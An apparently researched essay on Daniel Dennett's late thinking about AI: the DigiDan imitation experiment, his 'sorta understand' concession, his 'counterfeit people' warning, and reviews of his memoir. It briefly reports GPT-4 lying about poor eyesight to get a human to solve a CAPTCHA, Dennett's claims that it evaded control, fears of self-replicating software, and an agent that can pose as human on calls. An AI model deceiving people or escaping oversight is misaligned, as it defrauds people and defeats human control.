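| Judges | Number | Correct picks | Average rating, Dennett | Average rating, DigiDan |
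|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Ordinary participants | 98 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

The researchers had expected the experts to score at least 80%. Even the 51% they scored slightly overstates their ability to pick out Dennett's answers, because two of the questions contained a clue. Dennett called the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor "Dave" and "Jerry", while DigiDan used their surnames. The experts scored 80% and 76% on those two questions and averaged 44% on the other eight. DigiDan also wasn't reciting its training texts. A search of its answers for runs of six or more words that also occurred in those texts found 21, nearly all of them stock phrases or book titles.

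One question was whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. Dennett answered that today's smart machines "don't have beliefs because they aren't able to act on them", and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five of the 25 experts picked this answer. Eleven picked one in which DigiDan said that some robots probably had beliefs already and mentioned the work of Rodney Brooks's MIT group, which built Cog.

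The experts had good reason to choose DigiDan's answer, since Dennett had long credited chess computers with beliefs and desires. In July 2022 he told the researchers he wished he had added a sentence saying that chess computers are agents "of sorts", though very limited ones. Arguably, Dennett's own answer was stricter about machines than his published theory, and DigiDan's was closer to it.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues emphasise that this was not a Turing test, because the judges couldn't ask questions. They assumed that the experts would have exposed DigiDan if they could have conversed with it. DigiDan could process only about 1,500 words at a time, so it couldn't have used anything said much earlier.

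### "Sorta"

A year later, Dennett conceded much more. In Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*, an interview about the memoir, he called large language models "largely unanticipated, certainly by me". The Goodreads reviewer Liedzeit reports that Dennett also added a last-minute postscript, dated June 2023, on page 276 of the memoir. In it, according to the reviewer, Dennett took back his claim that these models do not understand and granted that they "sorta understand".

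In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), Dennett used "sorta" as a semi-technical term for having a mental capacity to some degree. He took the idea from evolution. Mammals evolved through a long series of animals that were sorta mammals, so there was no first mammal, and nobody can say where in the series the real ones begin. He thought minds were like this too, with parts that only sorta understand their jobs, made of simpler parts that understand even less.

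The word therefore puts language models on the same scale as people but doesn't specify how high they are on it. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* applied the scale in 2023, writing that the intentional stance hardly helps with thermostats, works very thoroughly for humans, and helps somewhat with ChatGPT, "but it gives out pretty quickly".

On this reading, the postscript corrected something that had never fitted Dennett's theory well. A philosopher who allows a thermostat a kind of belief can't easily deny outright that ChatGPT understands anything. It is harder to say whether his defence of the Turing test as a quick probe should have taken him further than "sorta". But in June 2023, a judge who probed well could still find the models failing in ways that no competent person would, so "sorta" was a fair description.

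But Dennett's argument sets no limit on how much a machine could understand. He denied that people have some inner meaning that machines lack, so he could tell real understanding from a good imitation only by finding where the imitation fails. The *Sphex* wasp, for example, shows her lack of understanding when someone moves her prey. If skilled judges with plenty of time can no longer find such failures in a model, his theory gives him no reason to say that it understands less than they do. Models have become far more capable since 2023, and by the same reasoning he would have to credit them with more understanding. He wouldn't have to call them conscious, because conversation is only indirect evidence of whether a system can examine its own states in the way he described to Russell.

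The memoir ends with a chapter titled "What If I'm Wrong?" In *A Welcome Diversion Around Dennett*, psybertron takes it to be about the value of documenting errors, both Dennett's and other people's. Neither this review nor the Goodreads readers who mention the chapter report any concession in it about AI. Dennett also raises the question in the prologue, which reprints an essay he wrote after emergency heart surgery in 2006. In the essay, he admired doctors for making a habit of asking it, and for working in a field where good intentions "count for almost nothing" if the doctor is wrong and should have known better.

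### Counterfeit people

Dennett's late warning about AI was less of a reversal. In 2019 he had attacked machines that pose as people, and by 2022 he was already discussing counterfeiting in an interview with *The Economist*. But he grew more worried. In Brooklyn he had said he was "not deathly afraid right now". In 2023 he told Tufts Now that the subject was taking up almost all his energy, and that he had just given a talk in Santa Fe whose whole point was "to scare the bejesus out of" the audience. Drawing on the memoir, the blog Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that DigiDan may have been part of what unsettled him.

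Dennett made his case in "The Problem of Counterfeit People", an essay published in *The Atlantic* in May 2023. In *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls receiving the manuscript the night before he testified to the US Senate about AI.

Dennett began with counterfeiting, which societies have always punished severely because false money undermines the trust that trade depends on. AI now lets anybody make false people who can pass as real online, and he called these "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". Even if people learn to detect them, trust will suffer enormously, since everyone will have to keep checking. Companies and governments that control many such fakes can use people's fears to steer their attention, and then their beliefs and votes. Some people will give up on telling true from false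 and stop paying attention altogether. Dennett argued that both outcomes harm democracy, which depends on the informed consent of the governed.

He also thought the fakes could get out of control, because "unlike nuclear bombs, these weapons can reproduce". He told Tufts Now that software can evolve because it copies itself very accurately, with occasional changes. Darwin had seen that people domesticate a species by controlling its reproduction. Rats, pigeons and bedbugs live off human beings, but people don't control how they breed, so they evolve to their own advantage. Dennett thought some software could now evolve in the same way, outside human control.

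That argument treats two possibilities as one. Deepfakes can spread and change because people pass them on, as they do rumours, which requires no abilities in the software itself. Dennett also had in mind software that copies other software without human involvement, as predicted by his friend Susan Blackmore, author of *The Meme Machine*. His evidence that this had become possible was a test in which, he said, GPT-4 worked out that it was being tested, evaded control, and got a human to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) by claiming to have poor eyesight. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 confirms the lie about eyesight but does not mention that the model recognised the test or escaped control, and it reports that testers found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself. The argument is stronger when people do the spreading, which also explains why Dennett wanted to outlaw "passing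 along" counterfeit people as well as making them.

His main technical proposal was a watermark modelled on the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on banknotes. Many photocopiers detect the pattern and block copying. Makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that detects the watermark in AI output and warns the user. He wanted "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled the watermarks or passed on technology without them, and he wanted AI companies to be liable for any misuse of their products or of anything those products produced.

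The comparison with banknotes is weaker than it seems. The rings are on genuine money, so a note without them is suspect, but Dennett's watermark would be on the fakes, so a fake without one would look genuine. A swindler who runs his own model can leave it off. The scheme would catch fakes from companies that obey the law, and the penalties would have to deal with everyone else.

Accounts differ on how severe Dennett thought the penalties should be. In a BBC interview with Tom Chatfield, which jmason.ie (2026) quotes, he asked for stiff penalties, "same as we do for counterfeit money". Hofstadter, in his tribute in the memoir's paperback, remembers him wanting far harsher ones. Dennett also told Chatfield that making an AI more human should be "a mark of shame, not pride".

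### Objections

Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called the essay alarmist. Dennett agreed, telling Tufts Now "I'm an alarmist" and adding that he would be grateful to anyone who could show him he was wrong. Schliesser also noted that the essay was scathing about the "AI community", many of whom were Dennett's fans. Philosophical Disquisitions links him to another objection, that democracy needs only the consent of the governed, whether or not it is informed. Voters have never been very well informed, and democracies have survived. But this objection has little force if the fakes can also make it look as though people have consented when they haven't.

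Philosophers were more interested in whether Dennett's own theory of mind allowed him to use the word "counterfeit". If a thing has beliefs and desires whenever the intentional stance reliably predicts its behavior, as Dennett held, then a fake person whose behavior can be predicted this way has them too. One commenter on Daily Nous asked what Dennett would say to someone who finds it useful to treat counterfeit people as if they were real, and doubted that he had left himself "much principled ground to stand on".

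Another commenter there replied, I think correctly, that Dennett was writing about counterfeit *people* and had never said that everything with beliefs is a person. His 1976 essay "Conditions of Personhood", reprinted in *Brainstorms*, denies this by making beliefs and desires only one of six conditions. A person must also be able to treat others as having minds, use language, and be self-conscious in a special way. Language models have made the middle conditions on that list look easier to meet than they did in 1976, so whether something counts as a person now depends mostly on self-consciousness and responsibility.

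Discussing responsibility in the Brooklyn debate, Dennett had said that software has a kind of invulnerability because its owners can back it up and restore it. People trust each other's promises partly because a person who breaks one has something to lose. A machine that passes as a person gets this trust without taking that risk. That would make it a counterfeit in much the same sense as a forged banknote, even if its beliefs were real.

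Philosophical Disquisitions argues that most of the danger would remain even if the machines were equivalent to people in every important way. A government that could send out a million loyal agents to manipulate voters would be a threat whether the agents were people or machines, and AI makes such an army cheap and easy to control.

The same blog casts more doubt on Dennett's motives. It cites studies in which generative AI raised the output of less skilled workers most, and suggests that highly educated people may fear losing their advantages. This isn't a very persuasive account of Dennett, who had retired in 2022 and said that jobs were not his main concern. It also wouldn't make his argument wrong, as the blog more or less acknowledges. Its better objection is that AI can manipulate people without resembling a person. This is true, so a ban on counterfeit people would leave a good part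 of the problem in place.

### Avatars and disclosure rules in 2026

Counterfeit people have become much more convincing since Dennett's essay. In *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (Nautilus, October 2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth describes Griffin, an avatar that its maker, Tavus, presents as the first AI product to pass a Turing test with sound and video. Seth quotes Dennett's essay at length and says he can't think of one legitimate use for an avatar that people can't tell from a human being.

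He traces the idea to a conference around 2018, where a company proposed to preserve interviews with Holocaust survivors so that German schoolchildren could still ask them questions. Recorded clips would answer most questions. For the rest, AI would make up a reply in the survivor's voice, and nobody could know whether the survivor would have said it. DigiDan had shown how badly this can go when it answered a question about animals with the claim that chimpanzees very probably cannot suffer. The experts rated this answer as nothing like Dennett, but a student who had never read him could not have known that.

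Marcus gives examples of ordinary fraud. A Canadian lost hundreds of thousands of dollars to a deepfaked video of Prime Minister Mark Carney, and users of the AI agent OpenClaw can have it phone people and pretend to be human.

The law has moved towards disclosure. Since 2019, California has banned people from using bots that hide what they are to sell something or influence a vote. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, and to label deepfakes. The Act set these duties to start in August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In 2026, Marcus was still calling for a US federal law. He wrote that some states were trying to deal with the problem while the federal government tried to limit their power to regulate AI.

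All of this is milder than what Dennett asked for. A disclosure rule lets a company sell a perfectly convincing avatar as long as the company says what it is. Dennett's own experience suggests that disclosure may not be enough. He told the Brooklyn audience about a teaching assistant who shook Cog's hand, which was on an arm clamped to a bench. She knew it was a robot, but she still screamed, "It's alive!" He predicted that the hard part would be convincing people that robots were *not* conscious. Current Affairs' *Ban Lifelike AI Immediately* predicts that companies will exploit that confusion by demanding rights for their machines, and argues that robots should look and sound like robots. Marcus would even stop chatbots from using the word "I".

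## How reviewers judged the book

Reviewers of the memoir wrote mostly about Dennett's character, his quarrels and his theory of consciousness. They said little about his warning about counterfeit people, though it got plenty of attention elsewhere in 2023.

### Vanity

The Sunday Times ran Bryan Appleyard's review in September 2023 under the headline "A masterclass in vanity". Two weeks later The Observer ran Stuart Jeffries's review under "An engaging, vexing memoir with a humility bypass". Dennett's research centre at Tufts University includes both headlines in its list of the coverage, *Reviews, interviews, and videos*.

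Jeffries thought the memoir made an interesting thinker into a dull protagonist. He called Dennett "unremittingly self-hagiographic" and wrote "ugh" in the margins of his copy wherever he found professorial preening. He accepted that Dennett was one of the few philosophers to go beyond armchair reasoning and study AI and neuroscience, but he found Dennett's account of that work boastful too. A blogger delighted by the review copied out its main paragraph in *At last, someone has taken the proper measure of Dan Dennett* (2023).

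His main evidence was a remark by the philosopher Don Ross, which Dennett repeats in the memoir: "Dan believes modesty is a virtue to be reserved for special occasions." Several other reviewers quoted the line and drew different conclusions from it. Jeffries thought only a conceited man would pass it on. Anil Gomes (2024), in the London Review of Books, added drily, "It shows." Joe Humphreys, in *I've Been Thinking by Daniel C Dennett, and Free Agents* (The Irish Times, 2023), counted it in Dennett's favour as an admission of his foibles, though he still found the self-regard "at times cloying".

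Julian Baggini, who reviewed the book and interviewed Dennett for Prospect, thought Dennett had earned his confidence and was self-aware enough to avoid arrogance. Dennett admits to a lazy streak and says that somebody with a stronger character could have done much more. He also quotes his Oxford supervisor, Gilbert Ryle, who said that there were much cleverer chaps but that Dennett had a fire in his belly. In her Philosophy Now review, *I've Been Thinking by Daniel Dennett*, Jane O'Grady called him "disarmingly modest" in some ways, because he presents himself as an inquisitive amateur who likes to take complicated things apart and find out what they are for.

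Gomes has better evidence for the charge than Dennett's tone. Dennett says he enjoys watching other philosophers rediscover his ideas without acknowledging him, yet he keeps claiming credit for those ideas throughout the book. But he could also be generous, though he seems to have been more so toward earlier thinkers than later ones. He told Nigel Warburton in *Favorite Books*, a Five Books interview, that lots of people had shared his early insight that learning is evolution in the brain, and he named Darwin and John Dewey among them.

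O'Grady complained that readers get little sense of Dennett's wife, Susan, as a person, although the couple had been married for sixty years and the index has many entries for her. In the book, Susan agrees to his plans, looks after the children and helps to dig drains. O'Grady wondered whether someone who thinks of people as "virtual computers" should write a memoir, though she acknowledged that he might just be reticent.

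David Marchese of The New York Times asked Dennett why the memoir has only one paragraph on the loss of a baby in the late 1960s, which Dennett calls the saddest and most terrifying time of his life. Dennett replied that he had cut hundreds of pages about his emotional life because "this isn't a tell-all book." The biologist Jerry Coyne (2023) reprints the exchange in *Dan Dennett*. Dennett's answer explains the brevity, but he kept stories about recording a song in a studio and trying hang-gliding, which Baggini would have cut.

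### The academic bullies

In his chapter on academic bullies, Dennett identifies them by name. In his New Statesman review, *What Daniel Dennett gets wrong*, Thomas Nagel (2023) lists four: the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould, the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, John Searle, and Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who held that the brain thinks in an inner language. Baggini adds the journalist Andrew Brown. Dennett mentions the linguist Noam Chomsky only in passing, because he had already published his stories about Chomsky elsewhere.

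Dennett used "bullies" to mean powerful people who humiliate others, criticise them unfairly and misrepresent their work. Gould, Fodor and Searle had all once been his friends. Baggini asked why he had picked this kind of misconduct and not, say, sexual misbehaviour. Dennett left that subject to others, though he agreed that such misbehaviour had been common and said that some of his male colleagues at Irvine in the 1960s had openly regarded female students as a perk of the job.

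Humphreys enjoyed the gossip but thought the stakes were often lower than Dennett made out. In his view, Searle came out worst and had apparently taken Dennett's criticism of the Chinese room very personally. Nagel pointed out that Dennett recommends trying to understand opponents, not treating them with contempt, and not winning by caricature. He thought Dennett mostly followed this advice but could treat philosophy as a form of combat with teams, winners and losers. Jeffries was harsher. He found the score-settling "chippy" and undignified, partly because some of the opponents were long dead.

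Dennett defended the chapter in two interviews. He told Tufts Now that bullies "have squashed really good people" and had ended careers. He told Baggini that the bullies had little power to punish him because he didn't depend on foundation grants. He therefore felt he should say in public what others would say only "over drinks in the bar late at night".

That is a good reason to criticise a powerful professor who is still working, but a weaker reason for a chapter in 2023. By then Gould (who died in 2002), Edelman (2014) and Fodor (2017) could no longer hurt anybody's career or reply. But Dennett had attacked Gould at length in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* in 1995 and had argued with Searle in print since 1980, and both men answered him. Jeffries's complaint would be more serious if Dennett had first made these criticisms in the memoir.

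Dennett called some of his opponents bullies, but reviewers found him kinder to others. O'Grady noticed that he writes about David Chalmers with some affection, even while accusing him of "sleight of hand". In a 2026 review, psybertron found him generous to critics who had helped him improve his ideas, including his own students.

Jacobin's *Daniel Dennett’s Dead-End Social Darwinism* (2024) treats the memoir's score-settling as petty and connects it to a "backward worldview". It accuses Dennett of spending fifty years using the language of Silicon Valley to sell a version of social Darwinism, by which it means the idea that adaptation leads to progress.

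The point about language is fair. For example, Dennett compared conscious experience to the icons on a computer screen and called it a "user illusion". But he didn't believe that adaptation leads to progress. His warning about software mentions bedbugs, which are very well adapted to living with people.

### Nagel's chocolate bar

Nagel had been at Harvard with Dennett and had disagreed with him about consciousness for decades. His best-known essay, "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), argues that no outside description can capture what an experience is like for the creature having it. He made the same objection in his review, using a chocolate bar as his example.

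Nagel wrote that when he tastes something pleasant, the taste has a particular quality, and that it seems undeniable that he is aware of that quality. Dennett denied this. He was a materialist, who held that the physical world is all that exists in its own right. On Dennett's view, Nagel believes that his experience has this special quality, and a scientist has to explain why he believes it but doesn't have to assume that the belief is true. Dennett called this way of studying other people's experience heterophenomenology and said it was standard practice in cognitive science.

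Nagel thought this was backwards, and wrote that "only a philosopher could convince himself of something so implausible." Descartes had argued that a person can be wrong about the outside world, since he may be dreaming, but not about how things seem to him, because he experiences that directly. If Descartes was right, a theory based only on what outside observers can see leaves out the experience it is supposed to explain.

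Dennett had answered this objection for most of his career by saying that he rejected a picture of consciousness, not consciousness itself. He told Baggini that pain, suffering and yearning all exist, but "They're just not what you think they are." He called the picture he rejected the Cartesian theatre, in which experience is a show that someone inside the head watches. He thought that many brain processes compete for influence, and that a person is conscious of whichever ones win. The philosopher Keith Frankish defended him in a tribute after his death, writing that Dennett "took broken concepts and mended them".

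O'Grady describes one of Dennett's better arguments for this. People say they can picture the American flag in their mind's eye, but they find it hard to say whether the red of its stripes is darker or more orange than the red of Santa Claus's suit. That would be odd if they were looking at a picture. The example suggests that people can be wrong about how detailed their experience is. This is a problem for Descartes, but less of one for Nagel, who could agree that he is often unsure of the exact shade and still insist that he experiences *some* red.

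Nagel called Dennett a "revisionist". Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, take this as a charge that Dennett changed the subject. They reply that critics such as Nagel assume that intuition has already settled what "consciousness" means and that no scientific discovery could change it. Dennett thought that philosophers should revise their concepts as science advances. Chemists, for example, kept the word "atom", from the Greek for "uncuttable", after physicists had split one.

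This is a good defence of revising concepts in general, but it leaves open how much of a concept one can discard before changing the subject. Nagel thinks Dennett threw out the one part that mattered. The philosopher Galen Strawson agreed, writing in a letter to the London Review of Books that if Dennett was right, nobody has ever felt pain or joy, "not really".

Strawson was responding to Gomes, who had objected that Dennett may have been trying to solve a problem that didn't exist. Beliefs don't appear in physics, but physics doesn't rule them out either, so Gomes saw no need to combine the two in a single account. He suspected that Dennett saw a need because Dennett assumed that anything science couldn't accommodate had to be supernatural. But Gomes sided with Dennett on one point, telling Strawson that it is hard to separate what seems obvious in experience from the theories people use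 to describe it.

Nagel's review ends more generously than its title suggests. "While I think he is wrong, I don't know what's right," he wrote, adding that working out even a mistaken theory can help when nobody is close to a solution.

The cognitive neuroscientist Liad Mudrik reviewed the memoir in Nature together with books by the geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux. *Consciousness is still a mystery* (CLÉiRIGh, 2023), a summary of her review, reports that all three authors think consciousness gave humans an evolutionary advantage but disagree about machines. Mitchell thinks an artificial system might become conscious if it had a body, senses, motives and the ability to learn. According to the summary, Dennett and LeDoux think only living things can be conscious.

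That is stricter than Dennett's position in the Brooklyn debate, where he ruled out conscious AI only in practice, and it is hard to reconcile with his work on Cog. The summary may misstate his view that conscious AI won't be built as a claim that it can't be.

Mudrik added that whether building such a machine is a good idea is a different question. In 2025, Tufts held a symposium in Dennett's honour called "Let's Talk About (Artificial) Consciousness". Tufts Now's *Can AI Be Conscious?* (2025) reports that the experts there debated whether AI could be conscious and that most agreed conscious AI would not be a good thing, which Dennett had also said in Brooklyn.

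### A guide to thinking

Dennett wanted readers to learn from his working habits, and Warburton, who reviewed the memoir for the Times Literary Supplement, thought they could. The publisher's publicity quotes Warburton calling it a "generous book" in which Dennett reveals his doubts and unresolved questions along with what he has learned about thinking. Warburton admitted he might be biased, because *Brainstorms* and *The Mind's I* had enriched his student years.

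*Awake*, a post on the novelist Arnon Grunberg's website, reprints some of Warburton's examples. In one, Robert Nozick, a philosopher famous for his quick thinking, tells Dennett that he grasps complicated ideas so easily that he misses problems slower people notice. Another describes how to stay awake during a dull talk, while appearing to take notes, by writing down the first word you hear that contains an "a", then one with a "b", and so on through the alphabet.

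Psybertron picked out a story more useful to teachers. In 1971, Dennett gave his students unexpectedly low grades on their early drafts. He then had them criticise one another's writing in class, one sentence at a time, and it turned out that they could recognise good writing.

In the Five Books interview, Dennett told Warburton that he had put off reading Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* because a prominent evolutionary theorist had assured him it was pop science and not worth reading. He read it when Hofstadter urged him to, and it became one of the most important books in his life. He resolved never again to criticize a book he hadn't read. He also thought philosophers relied too much on argument, which he saw more as a way to keep ideas consistent than as a source of them. He had little patience with the habit of proposing a definition and then patching it every time someone found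 a counterexample.

The biologists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher, who reviewed the memoir for Science, also interviewed Dennett on Night Science, their podcast about scientific creativity. In their notes to the episode, *Daniel Dennett’s intuition pumps*, they suggest that he may be the most important living philosopher and say his intuition pumps are as indispensable for thinking as hammers and saws are for carpentry. Dennett had reason to be pleased by this praise from scientists, since he had told Warburton that many of them hold philosophy in contempt.

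Baggini thought that how Dennett did philosophy was arguably more important than what he concluded. But some of Dennett's advice is hard to follow. He told Baggini that it is important to find really smart people who will listen carefully and ask good questions. That is easier for someone who, at 23, got a job without an interview on his Oxford supervisor's recommendation. Dennett recognised this to some extent, telling Tufts Now that he had been so lucky that he probably underestimated how hard other people find it to lead a meaningful life.

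The memoir is also not the best introduction to his philosophy. Nagel and Kirkus Reviews both direct newcomers to his earlier books, though Kirkus gave the memoir a starred review and called it "rollicking". Psybertron thought it summarised his arguments well, but already knew nearly all of them.

### AI in the reviews and the interviews

Baggini's long article doesn't mention AI. Nagel mentions it in one clause, listing the "frequently exaggerated claims made for AI" among the controversies Dennett took part in. Kirkus mentions Dennett's scepticism about AI in half a sentence. O'Grady names Minsky and Papert among Dennett's friends and discusses his comparison of minds with computers, but doesn't mention chatbots or his warnings about AI.

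Gomes came closest to addressing the question that language models raise for Dennett's theory. He noted that the intentional stance could lead people to count too many things as believers, including chess computers and perhaps even alarm clocks. But he presented this as an old worry and didn't apply it to ChatGPT, although millions of people were talking to it by June 2024.

Interviewers were much more interested in AI than reviewers were. The Tufts list has 22 entries under interviews, and six of them mention AI or fake people in their titles, beginning with the actor Alan Alda's "Fake People Aren't Funny" in July 2023. None of the review titles on the list mentions either. Marchese asked about AI and ChatGPT so often that Coyne, who admired the memoir, complained that these subjects "bore me to tears".

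Timing partly explains the difference between the reviews and the interviews. Reviewers were judging a life story that mostly took place long before ChatGPT. Interviewers could ask about Dennett's essay on counterfeit people, which was only a few months old and which he was eager to discuss.

Rachel Slade (2023), who visited Dennett in Maine that summer for the magazine Down East, called the memoir "delightful" but wrote that he might now be best known for his work on AI. She also discussed his 1968 essay on the subject, in which he argued that having an intuition simply means reaching a conclusion without knowing how. He thought a computer program could do that too, even if it used brute force. During her visit, he told her not to worry about whether AI was conscious or alive. He was scared that it could "replicate and hence evolve independently of us".
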